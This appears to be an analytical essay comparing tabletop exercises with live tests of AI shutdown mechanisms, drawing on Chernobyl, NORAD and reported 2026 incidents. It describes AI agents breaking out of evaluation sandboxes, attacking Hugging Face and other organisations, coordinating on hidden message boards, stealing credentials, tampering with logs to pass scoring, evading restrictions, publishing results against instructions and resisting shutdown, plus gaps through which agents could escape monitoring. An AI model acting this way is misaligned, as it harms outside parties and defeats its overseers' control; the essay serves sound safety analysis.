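Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had identified the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and said he would fix the problem, but made no changes. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

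A stop mechanism can therefore work in ordinary conditions and do harm in unusual ones. Testing the reactor's shutdown with its rods partly inserted would have given little warning of what happened when nearly all of them started from the top. An AI company could have a milder version of this problem. Revoking an idle agent's credentials is harmless, but revoking them while the agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave the company with two incomplete copies. Engineers would learn most by testing the stop at such moments, but a mistake then would also do the most damage.

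The Chernobyl operators also carried on after their plan had failed, changing the test conditions on the spot. The advisers' rule is that when a test can't proceed as planned, staff should stop it and evaluate any changes through a process arranged in advance.

A meeting might have prevented the Chernobyl accident more easily than any live test, because the fault was already known. An engineer who had read the report from Ignalina could have asked what would happen if the operators needed to shut down the reactor with the control rods fully withdrawn.

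### Test data in the missile warning system

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, says that somebody had accidentally fed test scenario data into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls that account a distortion and says the source was attack-simulation software being tested.

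*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is a set of memos explaining the incident to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites and radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and at bomber force headquarters received some of the sensor data directly and noticed the contradiction within a minute. Senior officers conferred and dismissed the attack as false in less than six minutes. The alarm still sent fighter aircraft and the government's airborne command post into the air, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

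Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, found this reassuring overall because people had caught the computer's mistake. One success would prove little by itself, but the officers also had a lot of practice with ambiguous signals. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about them and another 78 about possible threats to North America, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

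NORAD then banned staff from connecting the test computer to the live system without coordination and warning. It also spent $16 million to install a separate test centre with computers that did the same job as those in the live system.

Not every test could be run on a replica instead. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's communications equipment sent out false reports of an attack, and three days later its engineers ran the live system in the same configuration to find the cause. They reproduced the fault, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines for the second time that week. Hart and Goldwater report that investigators traced the errors to one faulty chip. A replica with a sound chip would not have shown the fault, so the engineers probably needed the real machine, but they could have warned the bomber crews or disconnected the outgoing lines first.

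The chip had caused a false alarm because of another test. NORAD continuously checked its lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD later switched to a different format for these checks. This made a false alarm much less likely, but the checks no longer showed that a real warning would get through correctly.

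### AI evaluations with an open internet connection

People at NORAD mistook a simulation for reality. In 2026, Anthropic told its models that real systems were part of a simulation, which made the opposite mistake possible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company ran with Irregular, an outside partner. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. According to the model's written instructions, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the environment did have internet access. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

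These tests measured what the models could do, but a shutdown test depends on the same kind of boundary. Each company seems to have relied on the other's understanding of the set-up, and nobody checked every route to the internet before starting or monitored the runs closely enough to step in. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

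The incidents were rare enough for spot checks to miss. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, rising to about 47% if they read 10%. Four of the six came from the same scenario, so running other scenarios thousands more times would not have exposed the fault in that one.

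Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it gave the models more of the blame, because some had explained away signs that the systems were real or had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The second account seems fairer. The open connection made the incidents possible, but one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

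OpenAI also disclosed two outside evaluations in which its models unexpectedly reached the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access to make a test more realistic, and that model took unauthorised actions too. Correct settings alone would therefore not have prevented every incident.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026, four AI companies made roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. The writer co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he is right that these outsiders had not agreed to take part in a test and had no chance to prepare for it.

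### Limiting the harm, and what it costs

Even a successful shutdown test that stops 4,000 agents for 20 minutes loses about 1,300 hours of their work, and the 59 tests needed to bring the bound down to 5% would lose nearly 79,000 hours. Operators can reduce this loss by starting with ten agents, then stopping one department's, and stopping the whole fleet only once or twice a year. However, the smaller tests can miss faults that appear only at full scale. For example, the server that revokes credentials might easily handle ten requests a second but reject most of 4,000 that arrive together.

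Abort rules set out in advance what will end a test and who can end it. At Chernobyl, such a rule could have required the staff to stop if they couldn't hold the reactor at 700 megawatts. For an AI company, aborting a shutdown test usually means turning the agents back on, so engineers have to know beforehand that they can do this safely. But an abort rule ends the test just as the system enters the unusual state that engineers know least about. They can study that state in a replica, but replicas differ from the original in both known and unnoticed ways.

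Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to use a monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of bounds. It also wants them to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is sensible because it still applies if somebody has left the connection open. But the evaluators then learn how the model behaves when it has been told its limits, and a real attacker or a careless customer may not mention any.

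Eurasia Review proposes that fictional reports in military exercises carry labels that survive copying and summarising, and that exercise software use credentials that expire and can't authorise real operations. A company could do much the same with the scripted alerts in a shutdown test. The article also suggests deliberately removing a label to see whether anyone stops the report before it reaches a real commander. It responds to the objection that too many controls make exercises slow and artificial by saying that the scenario can stay difficult as long as its outputs have limited powers outside the exercise. That works well for a war game, but in a live shutdown test the order must have real power over the agents, because otherwise the engineers will only have tested whether the limits work.

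Outsiders can also mistake a test for a real emergency. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. The danger is much smaller when customers suddenly lose their AI agents, but they may start their own emergency procedures or switch to another supplier. Warning them prevents this, but then the test can't show what they would do without a warning.

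## What have real shutdowns of AI systems shown?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI had to shut the agents down. Unlike in a planned test, staff had to find the problem before they could stop it. The attack lasted three days. OpenAI took another six days to raise the alert that led to the shutdown, and ten more to find a version of the model that was still running.

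OpenAI has since paused some of its training, told staff when to stop suspicious activity, and built a central stop mechanism called Control Room. Most of the public evidence on these measures comes from OpenAI.

### A first shutdown that did not last

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The company had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure everything the agents could do, and it relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

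Warning signs appeared well before the attack. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using a message board, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

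The agents' activity continued until 4 July, when it overwhelmed an internal server that supplied software packages. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC).

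OpenAI had already carried out a shutdown of sorts less than a week before the attack. Its engineers repaired the weaknesses they had found in the server. But many of the agents they restarted used a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was available, and those agents soon built another board. The incident response leaders did not know about the first board, although the on-call staff had found it more than a week earlier. Salem's staff made a similar mistake when they restarted a reactor without noticing that its breakers had failed.

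### From the attack to the last copy

The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Twenty-six minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the message board. The agents then went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI did not notice that its models were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop them from running at OpenAI and did not know whose they were. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's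 own data was safe.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. At 17:34, agents also solved one of their assigned hacking tasks.

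Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. That day, the responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, so the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

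By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model and its close relatives. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had received little traffic.

The delays fall on the five links of a shutdown as follows:

| Link | What happened | Delay |
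|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Agents got back online on 8 July, and the alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July | 11½ days |
| Deciding | Staff saw misbehaviour on 27 June but took no agents offline until 5 July, after a server had failed | About 8 days |
| Deciding and conveying | The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Mechanism acting | Responders stopped the active runs and had blocked new ones by 20 July | Unknown, because OpenAI gives no finishing time |
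| Confirming | Staff reported a complete shutdown by 23 July and found another version running on 29 July | 6 days |

A faster stop mechanism would have saved at most a few hours. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, provided OpenAI had not restarted it ten days later with the same model.

The warning that didn't reach OpenAI's leaders doesn't fit the table neatly, because the information had to travel up from the people who had seen the message board to the people who could have ordered a stop. A tabletop exercise might well have exposed this problem. A facilitator could have described agents leaving notes for each other and asked the staff on call whom they would tell.

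The times come from OpenAI's records, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. The start times are precise, but the end times are much less precise.

Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and its partner Redwood Research also investigated the incident, but not the shutdown. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report covers 26 June to 13 July, so it cannot confirm how quickly OpenAI stopped anything from 19 July onwards.

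Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that agents tried to tamper with logs to make the scoring system accept their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its monitors rely on. Even so, an operator who wants to confirm that such agents have stopped should use records the agents cannot edit.

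### Pauses, and where the computing power went

On 20 July, OpenAI also closed the container service that gives each agent its own isolated computer environment during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the closure was temporary and that the service came back with significant additional restrictions. OpenAI does not give the hour the service closed or reopened.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still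 on hold on 18 August.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will stop valuable work when they are worried. But they show little about how fast the company could stop everything in an emergency, because the leaders had time to consider each one. The pauses also did not end the problem. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that OpenAI paused training new models again in late September after a series of incidents with out-of-control agents.

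OpenAI also tracked the computing power it took away from one group of models. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the share of processors allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

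The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the restriction on Astra as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is fair, but the restriction did not fail, because OpenAI wanted to keep Astra out of weakly protected environments and could do so while moving researchers on to other models. It would have failed if the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole. A regulator with that aim would have to restrict the processors as well as the model, and check what they were running a week later.

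The figures cover one company, one week and one kind of training. OpenAI compared allocations before and after the restriction, so other changes that week could account for part of the shift. But the company says researchers also described finding other uses for the processors.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's post of 18 August also set out the 30-minute rule that the company has described to members of Congress. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

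The new rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the staff on call apparently felt they needed a good reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they could not have justified letting it continue by calling the alarm false, because they had already found the agents misusing the server.

The rule would have been harder to apply on 19 July, because staff did not know at first which activity was "the relevant activity" to pause. The alert concerned accounts on an internal server, and staff only later traced it to ExploitGym. A pause thirty minutes after the alert, at 12:33, would have come more than two hours before the agents first stole credentials that day, according to OpenAI's timeline. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by the type of task, agent or job.

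Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. In July, the agents shared credentials for Hugging Face's systems only 26 minutes after first seeing its internal data. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces, so a further 30 minutes of investigation could bring the total to an hour. Staff can stop an experiment sooner, and probably should if the agents have reached the internet.

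OpenAI repeated the rule in its technical report on 26 August. Articles on Control Room from that November don't mention any change to it, so the rule appears to still be in force. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, such as when the person on call sleeps through the alarm.

The company claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It may well be right, but it made this judgement after studying the incident and learning what to look for. The page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and failure to act was the problem on 27 June.

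### How much the monitors could see

The 30-minute rule starts with an alarm, so it doesn't protect against agents that the monitoring system doesn't cover. METR and Redwood Research examined this in a pilot exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate covers models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5.

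Between 6% and 25% of eligible traffic, meaning traffic the system could have monitored, therefore went unmonitored. The true gap could have been larger, because the researchers also found ways for agents to escape monitoring. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions. Two settings could also switch off monitoring for new agents.

OpenAI had earlier estimated that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, IT Brief UK reported. The two estimates may not cover the same agents, so METR's figure does not prove that OpenAI's was wrong. But a manager who had read only the lower figure could have started a tabletop exercise believing that nearly all traffic was monitored.

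The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information.

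Even so, this is the strongest outside evidence on any part of OpenAI's shutdown process. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff, and they looked for ways to defeat the system instead of asking people whether they thought it worked. Better monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

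### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express. It stops a job by cutting off the model's output, so it doesn't depend on the job's own code to shut itself down. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the process, which works roughly like this:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a written argument that the work is safe enough to run) and issues a job identifier.
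2. The code attaches the identifier to every request it makes for model output.
3. Before answering a request, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next check, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine stops producing output for that job.

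OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the shutdown order. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engines don't overwhelm Control Room with requests. An engine can presumably keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. This is the right choice for a stop mechanism, because agents would gain nothing by attacking it. But an ordinary software fault could also halt all of OpenAI's research jobs at once. Facebook's name servers used similar logic in 2021, which made that year's outage worse. If Control Room fails often, researchers will want exemptions from it.

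The 35 seconds cover only part of a shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts when the order reaches Control Room, after someone has detected the problem and decided to act. On 19 July, those steps took more than five hours, counting only from the alert.

The job's code also keeps running after the stop, but it can no longer get new instructions from the model. Staff would still have to deal separately with any credentials and queued actions.

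This problem arose in the July incident. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if Control Room had stopped all the earlier agents the week before, the keys would have stayed there until somebody found and removed them.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. The models that customers use run on separate systems. Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reports that these systems are more centralised and already have their own tools for shutting models down quickly, but it gives no stopping time for those tools.

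OpenAI says every research job that draws on a model is connected to Control Room. An outsider would want to check this first, because Control Room cannot refuse permission to an engine that never requests it. Another reason to check is that OpenAI believed on 23 July that it had shut down a whole family of models, then found another version six days later.

CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent test results for Control Room, how many jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were caused by false alarms. The Indian Express and ETV Bharat don't mention an independent test either. The 35-second maximum is therefore OpenAI's own figure, and it could describe how the cache is designed to work rather than a time measured under heavy load.

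A live shutdown test of Control Room would be fairly easy to design. Engineers could start a harmless job that uses several models, order a stop, and record when each engine produced its last output. They could then switch off Control Room for a few minutes and see whether any engine kept answering. The second test would interrupt a lot of research, but it would check the fail-closed design and reveal any engine that had never been connected to it.

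### Withdrawing a model that people are using

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had paused its own staff's access to another model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI added a monitor that watches a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and then restored limited access.

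Before restoring the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to stop. The command did no harm only because it timed out, so calling it minor seems generous.

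The replay tested detection on a running model, which is more informative than asking staff whether they would notice such behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what proportion of the actions the monitor caught. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement could have been luck.

One incident involving this model could not be undone. OpenAI had told it to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal Slack, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it. The consequences were harmless, and arguably useful, but a leaked password would have spread in the same way.

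Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026, would be a better guide to withdrawing a model from the public. To learn about stop mechanisms from it, we would need to know when the order came, when the last customer lost access, and whether copies on other companies' clouds stopped at the same time. Mondaq's legal commentary on that month's export-control order is useful on who has the authority to order a stop, but is weak evidence for such technical details.

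## What would a tabletop-only regime for AI shutdown miss?

Suppose the company with 4,000 agents holds a tabletop exercise on shutdown every three months and never triggers its stop mechanism outside an emergency. The right people attend, and the company fixes the problems they find. After two years it would probably have a clear policy on who can order a stop, an accurate contact list, and managers who have thought hard about what to tell customers. But it still would not have measured any of the five links, so it could not tell which was most likely to fail.

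### What stays unknown at each link

A facilitator's announcement leaves the alarms untested and can also make the problem too obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting everything from escalators to AI agents, describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task in small steps that each look reasonable, none of which would justify a stop. A scenario writer would probably compress those steps into one alarming sentence. In an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a monitor caught 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. To get a figure like that for its own alarms, the company would have to run them on misbehaving agents in a sealed environment and count what they caught.

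Deciding to stop a system is easier in a tabletop exercise, where a mistaken stop has no consequences. What people say they would do can also differ from what they do. A pilot whose approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, should break off the landing and go around. Most pilots could presumably give that answer in a classroom, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez, they go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

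Talking about a stop can still help people use it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have made the difference, though the death was also widely publicized.

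An order to stop AI agents may have to reach several companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the connections between the agent's program and outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. The model's developer, the company using the agent, a cloud provider and a data centre might each control different ones. In a tabletop, participants only have to pass the order to each other. They may notice that nobody has the cloud provider's emergency number, but they can't find out whether its night staff would act on a call from a stranger.

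Whoever receives a stop order has to check that it is genuine before obeying it, which takes time. In one case that Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Some recipients may refuse. The companies and internet bodies that fought the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, relied on voluntary cooperation. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A tabletop could show that the company has no contract requiring its cloud provider to help, but not how quickly the provider would respond if there were one.

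The company also needs to know how many of the 4,000 agents the mechanism reaches and what happens to them next. An engineer can list the ways an agent might retry, reroute or restart, but what it actually does depends on settings the engineer may not know about. In controlled experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A tabletop exercise cannot test for this behavior if it treats the system as passive.

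Some emergencies may also move too fast for people to intervene. For such accidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These trip without anyone making a decision or passing on an order, so a tabletop has even less to examine.

Confirming that a system has stayed stopped can take longer than any tabletop lasts, because queued actions and restarts may come hours later. A facilitator can skip to the next morning, but then has to invent what the staff find. Gruetzemacher warns that operators who relax containment before removing the threat end up back where they started, much as OpenAI did when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July.

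A live test can check for such problems only if it lasts long enough. A 20-minute test at lunchtime would miss most of them.

### A worked example

How much these gaps matter depends on how reliable each link is. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates for any real company, and multiplying them assumes that the links fail independently.

Suppose the company has a 0.90 chance of detecting the problem, a 0.90 chance of deciding to stop in time and a 0.95 chance of getting the order to every operator. The mechanism has a 0.80 chance of acting on every agent, and there is a 0.90 chance that the stop holds and somebody confirms it. The chance that the whole shutdown works is:

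0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

The shutdown fails almost half the time, even though no single link looks terrible. The table shows what happens when the company improves only some of the links.

| Case | Detecting | Deciding | Conveying | Mechanism | Confirming | Whole shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Perfect decision and communication | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
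| Weak decision | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Weak decision, perfect mechanism | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Weak decision, perfect detection, mechanism and confirmation | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Tabletops mostly improve deciding and conveying. If they made both perfect, the chance of a successful shutdown would rise only from 0.55 to 0.65. The three links that the company has never tested set that limit, and more tabletops would not raise it unless a participant happened to know about a fault. The company could do slightly better, reaching 0.66, by raising the mechanism's chance of working from 0.80 to 0.95 without improving its managers' performance.

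This argument for live tests is strong only if the managers are already good at deciding. Suppose two executives each think the other should give the order, and the chance of a timely decision is only 0.30. The shutdown then works 18% of the time. A perfect mechanism would raise this to just 23%, and perfecting detection and confirmation as well would raise it to only 29%. If a few good tabletops raised the chance of a timely decision to 0.90, the shutdown would work 55% of the time.

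Raising a link's chance of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q*/*p*, so the weakest link offers the most room for improvement. A company that runs only tabletops has no measurements with which to identify that link. Even if it knew that deciding and conveying had chances of 0.90 and 0.95, but knew nothing about the other three links, its chance of a successful shutdown could be anywhere from zero to 0.86.

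Real links are unlikely to be independent. A network failure could silence the alarm, cut off the telephones and prevent engineers from revoking credentials, all at once. If the company knows the five separate chances at the starting point but not how the failures overlap, the total could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.80.

Live tests may improve the decision to shut down AI systems as well as the mechanism for doing it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that the damage from it will be manageable. A manager who watched the company stop and restart its agents safely last month may therefore hesitate less in an emergency.

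### Is legal authority usually what is missing?

The best defence of tabletops is that the decision link is the weak one. Perez offers the largest body of evidence for this. He started with the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

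Perez counts something as a stop only if it interrupts the system, so withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't qualify. Perez codes a stop as available if somebody could have activated it, either by pressing a switch or by using a legal power.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In another 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, a stop was possible, but somebody would have had to build the technology.

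Financial Express summarized the whole 80% as incidents with no usable stop, implying that legal gaps accounted for about 64% of all incidents. In Perez's figures, the share is 506 of 1,213, or 42%.

That is still a lot of incidents, and the stops that did happen also seem to support the case for tabletops. Companies, regulators, courts and platforms made 209 of the 241 stops, while technical cutoffs inside the system made only 32. But a cutoff that works before anyone gets hurt is unlikely to appear in a database of harms, so the figures probably understate how often such cutoffs succeed.

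The pattern differs by type of system. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little human supervision. The counts below come from his totals and percentages.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal element missing | Technical element missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
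| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Most of the legal gaps involve non-agentic systems. American courts, for example, used the COMPAS algorithm for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers documented its flaws and defendants challenged it, but the courts had no process for suspending it. A tabletop with a few judges and officials could have exposed that gap in an afternoon, while a live shutdown test would have been almost pointless because a scoring program is easy to switch off.

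For agentic systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This counts against a tabletop-only regime, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 30 cases include 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car's failure to recognise a lorry in bright sunlight has little in common with the failure to stop 4,000 agents that keep running after an engineer revokes their credentials.

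The 47 agentic incidents in which a stop was available but unused are more helpful to defenders of tabletops, since they outnumber the 35 in which something was missing. A tabletop might help people who notice the danger but hesitate. People who never noticed it needed a better alarm, and the category doesn't show how many of the 47 incidents were of that kind.

All these counts depend on difficult judgements. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. In 273 of the 972 incidents in which nothing stopped the system, they disagreed about whether a stop was available or merely possible. When no other rule settled these disagreements, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, which reduces the number of legal gaps. He also reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which the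 models had agreed, and changed five.

Another of Perez's rules has the opposite effect. He told the models to code harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the victims mainly lacked a law requiring platforms to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Classifying those 249 as technical, on the grounds that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, would lower the legal share of the 632 cases from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice.

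The legal gaps he describes mostly concern whether a court, regulator or other outsider could force someone to stop, whereas a company's tabletop usually reveals confusion within the company. The company may have full authority over its own agents but not have decided which manager should use that authority.

Governments can use tabletops to look for the outside kind of gap. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that the US government had to improvise when it used an export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. He writes that it had no defined risk thresholds and no graduated options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable model, according to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, which isn't long for lawyers to work out what an unfamiliar order covers. Lieu has a reason to stress the gap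 because he is promoting his own bill on AI shutdown, but the awkward result supports his argument.

The defence of tabletops is therefore a good reason to use them to find missing authority, but a much weaker reason to rely on them alone, particularly for AI agents. A tabletop can establish that a named engineer has the authority to stop the agents, but the 47 unused stops are a reason to check whether she would notice the problem and act in time.

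### Thirty minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI's staff have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the company says Control Room then stops a job within 35 seconds. If both steps run to their limits, the technical stop takes less than 2% of the total time. Shortening the decision by one minute would save more time than eliminating the technical delay.

However, the 30-minute figure comes from a rule rather than a measurement. A tabletop can show that staff know the rule and agree on who applies it. It can't show how long they would take to act, because they are already awake, in the same room and expecting bad news. A scheduled live test can't show this either.

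To measure how long the decision takes, the company needs an unannounced drill. A few organisers could send a realistic false alert through the real monitoring system at a randomly chosen hour. They would record when someone acknowledged it, when that person logged in and when anyone gave the order to stop. They could limit the order to a small group of test agents, so that a correct decision didn't halt the whole company's work. The staff on call must not know that it is a drill until they have decided, because the delay comes from uncertainty about whether the danger is real.

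The organisers of a live test might find that the engineer on call slept through two alerts, or spent 25 minutes looking for a manager to approve an order she already had the authority to give. In a tabletop, she would probably have said, sincerely, that she would stop the agents at once.

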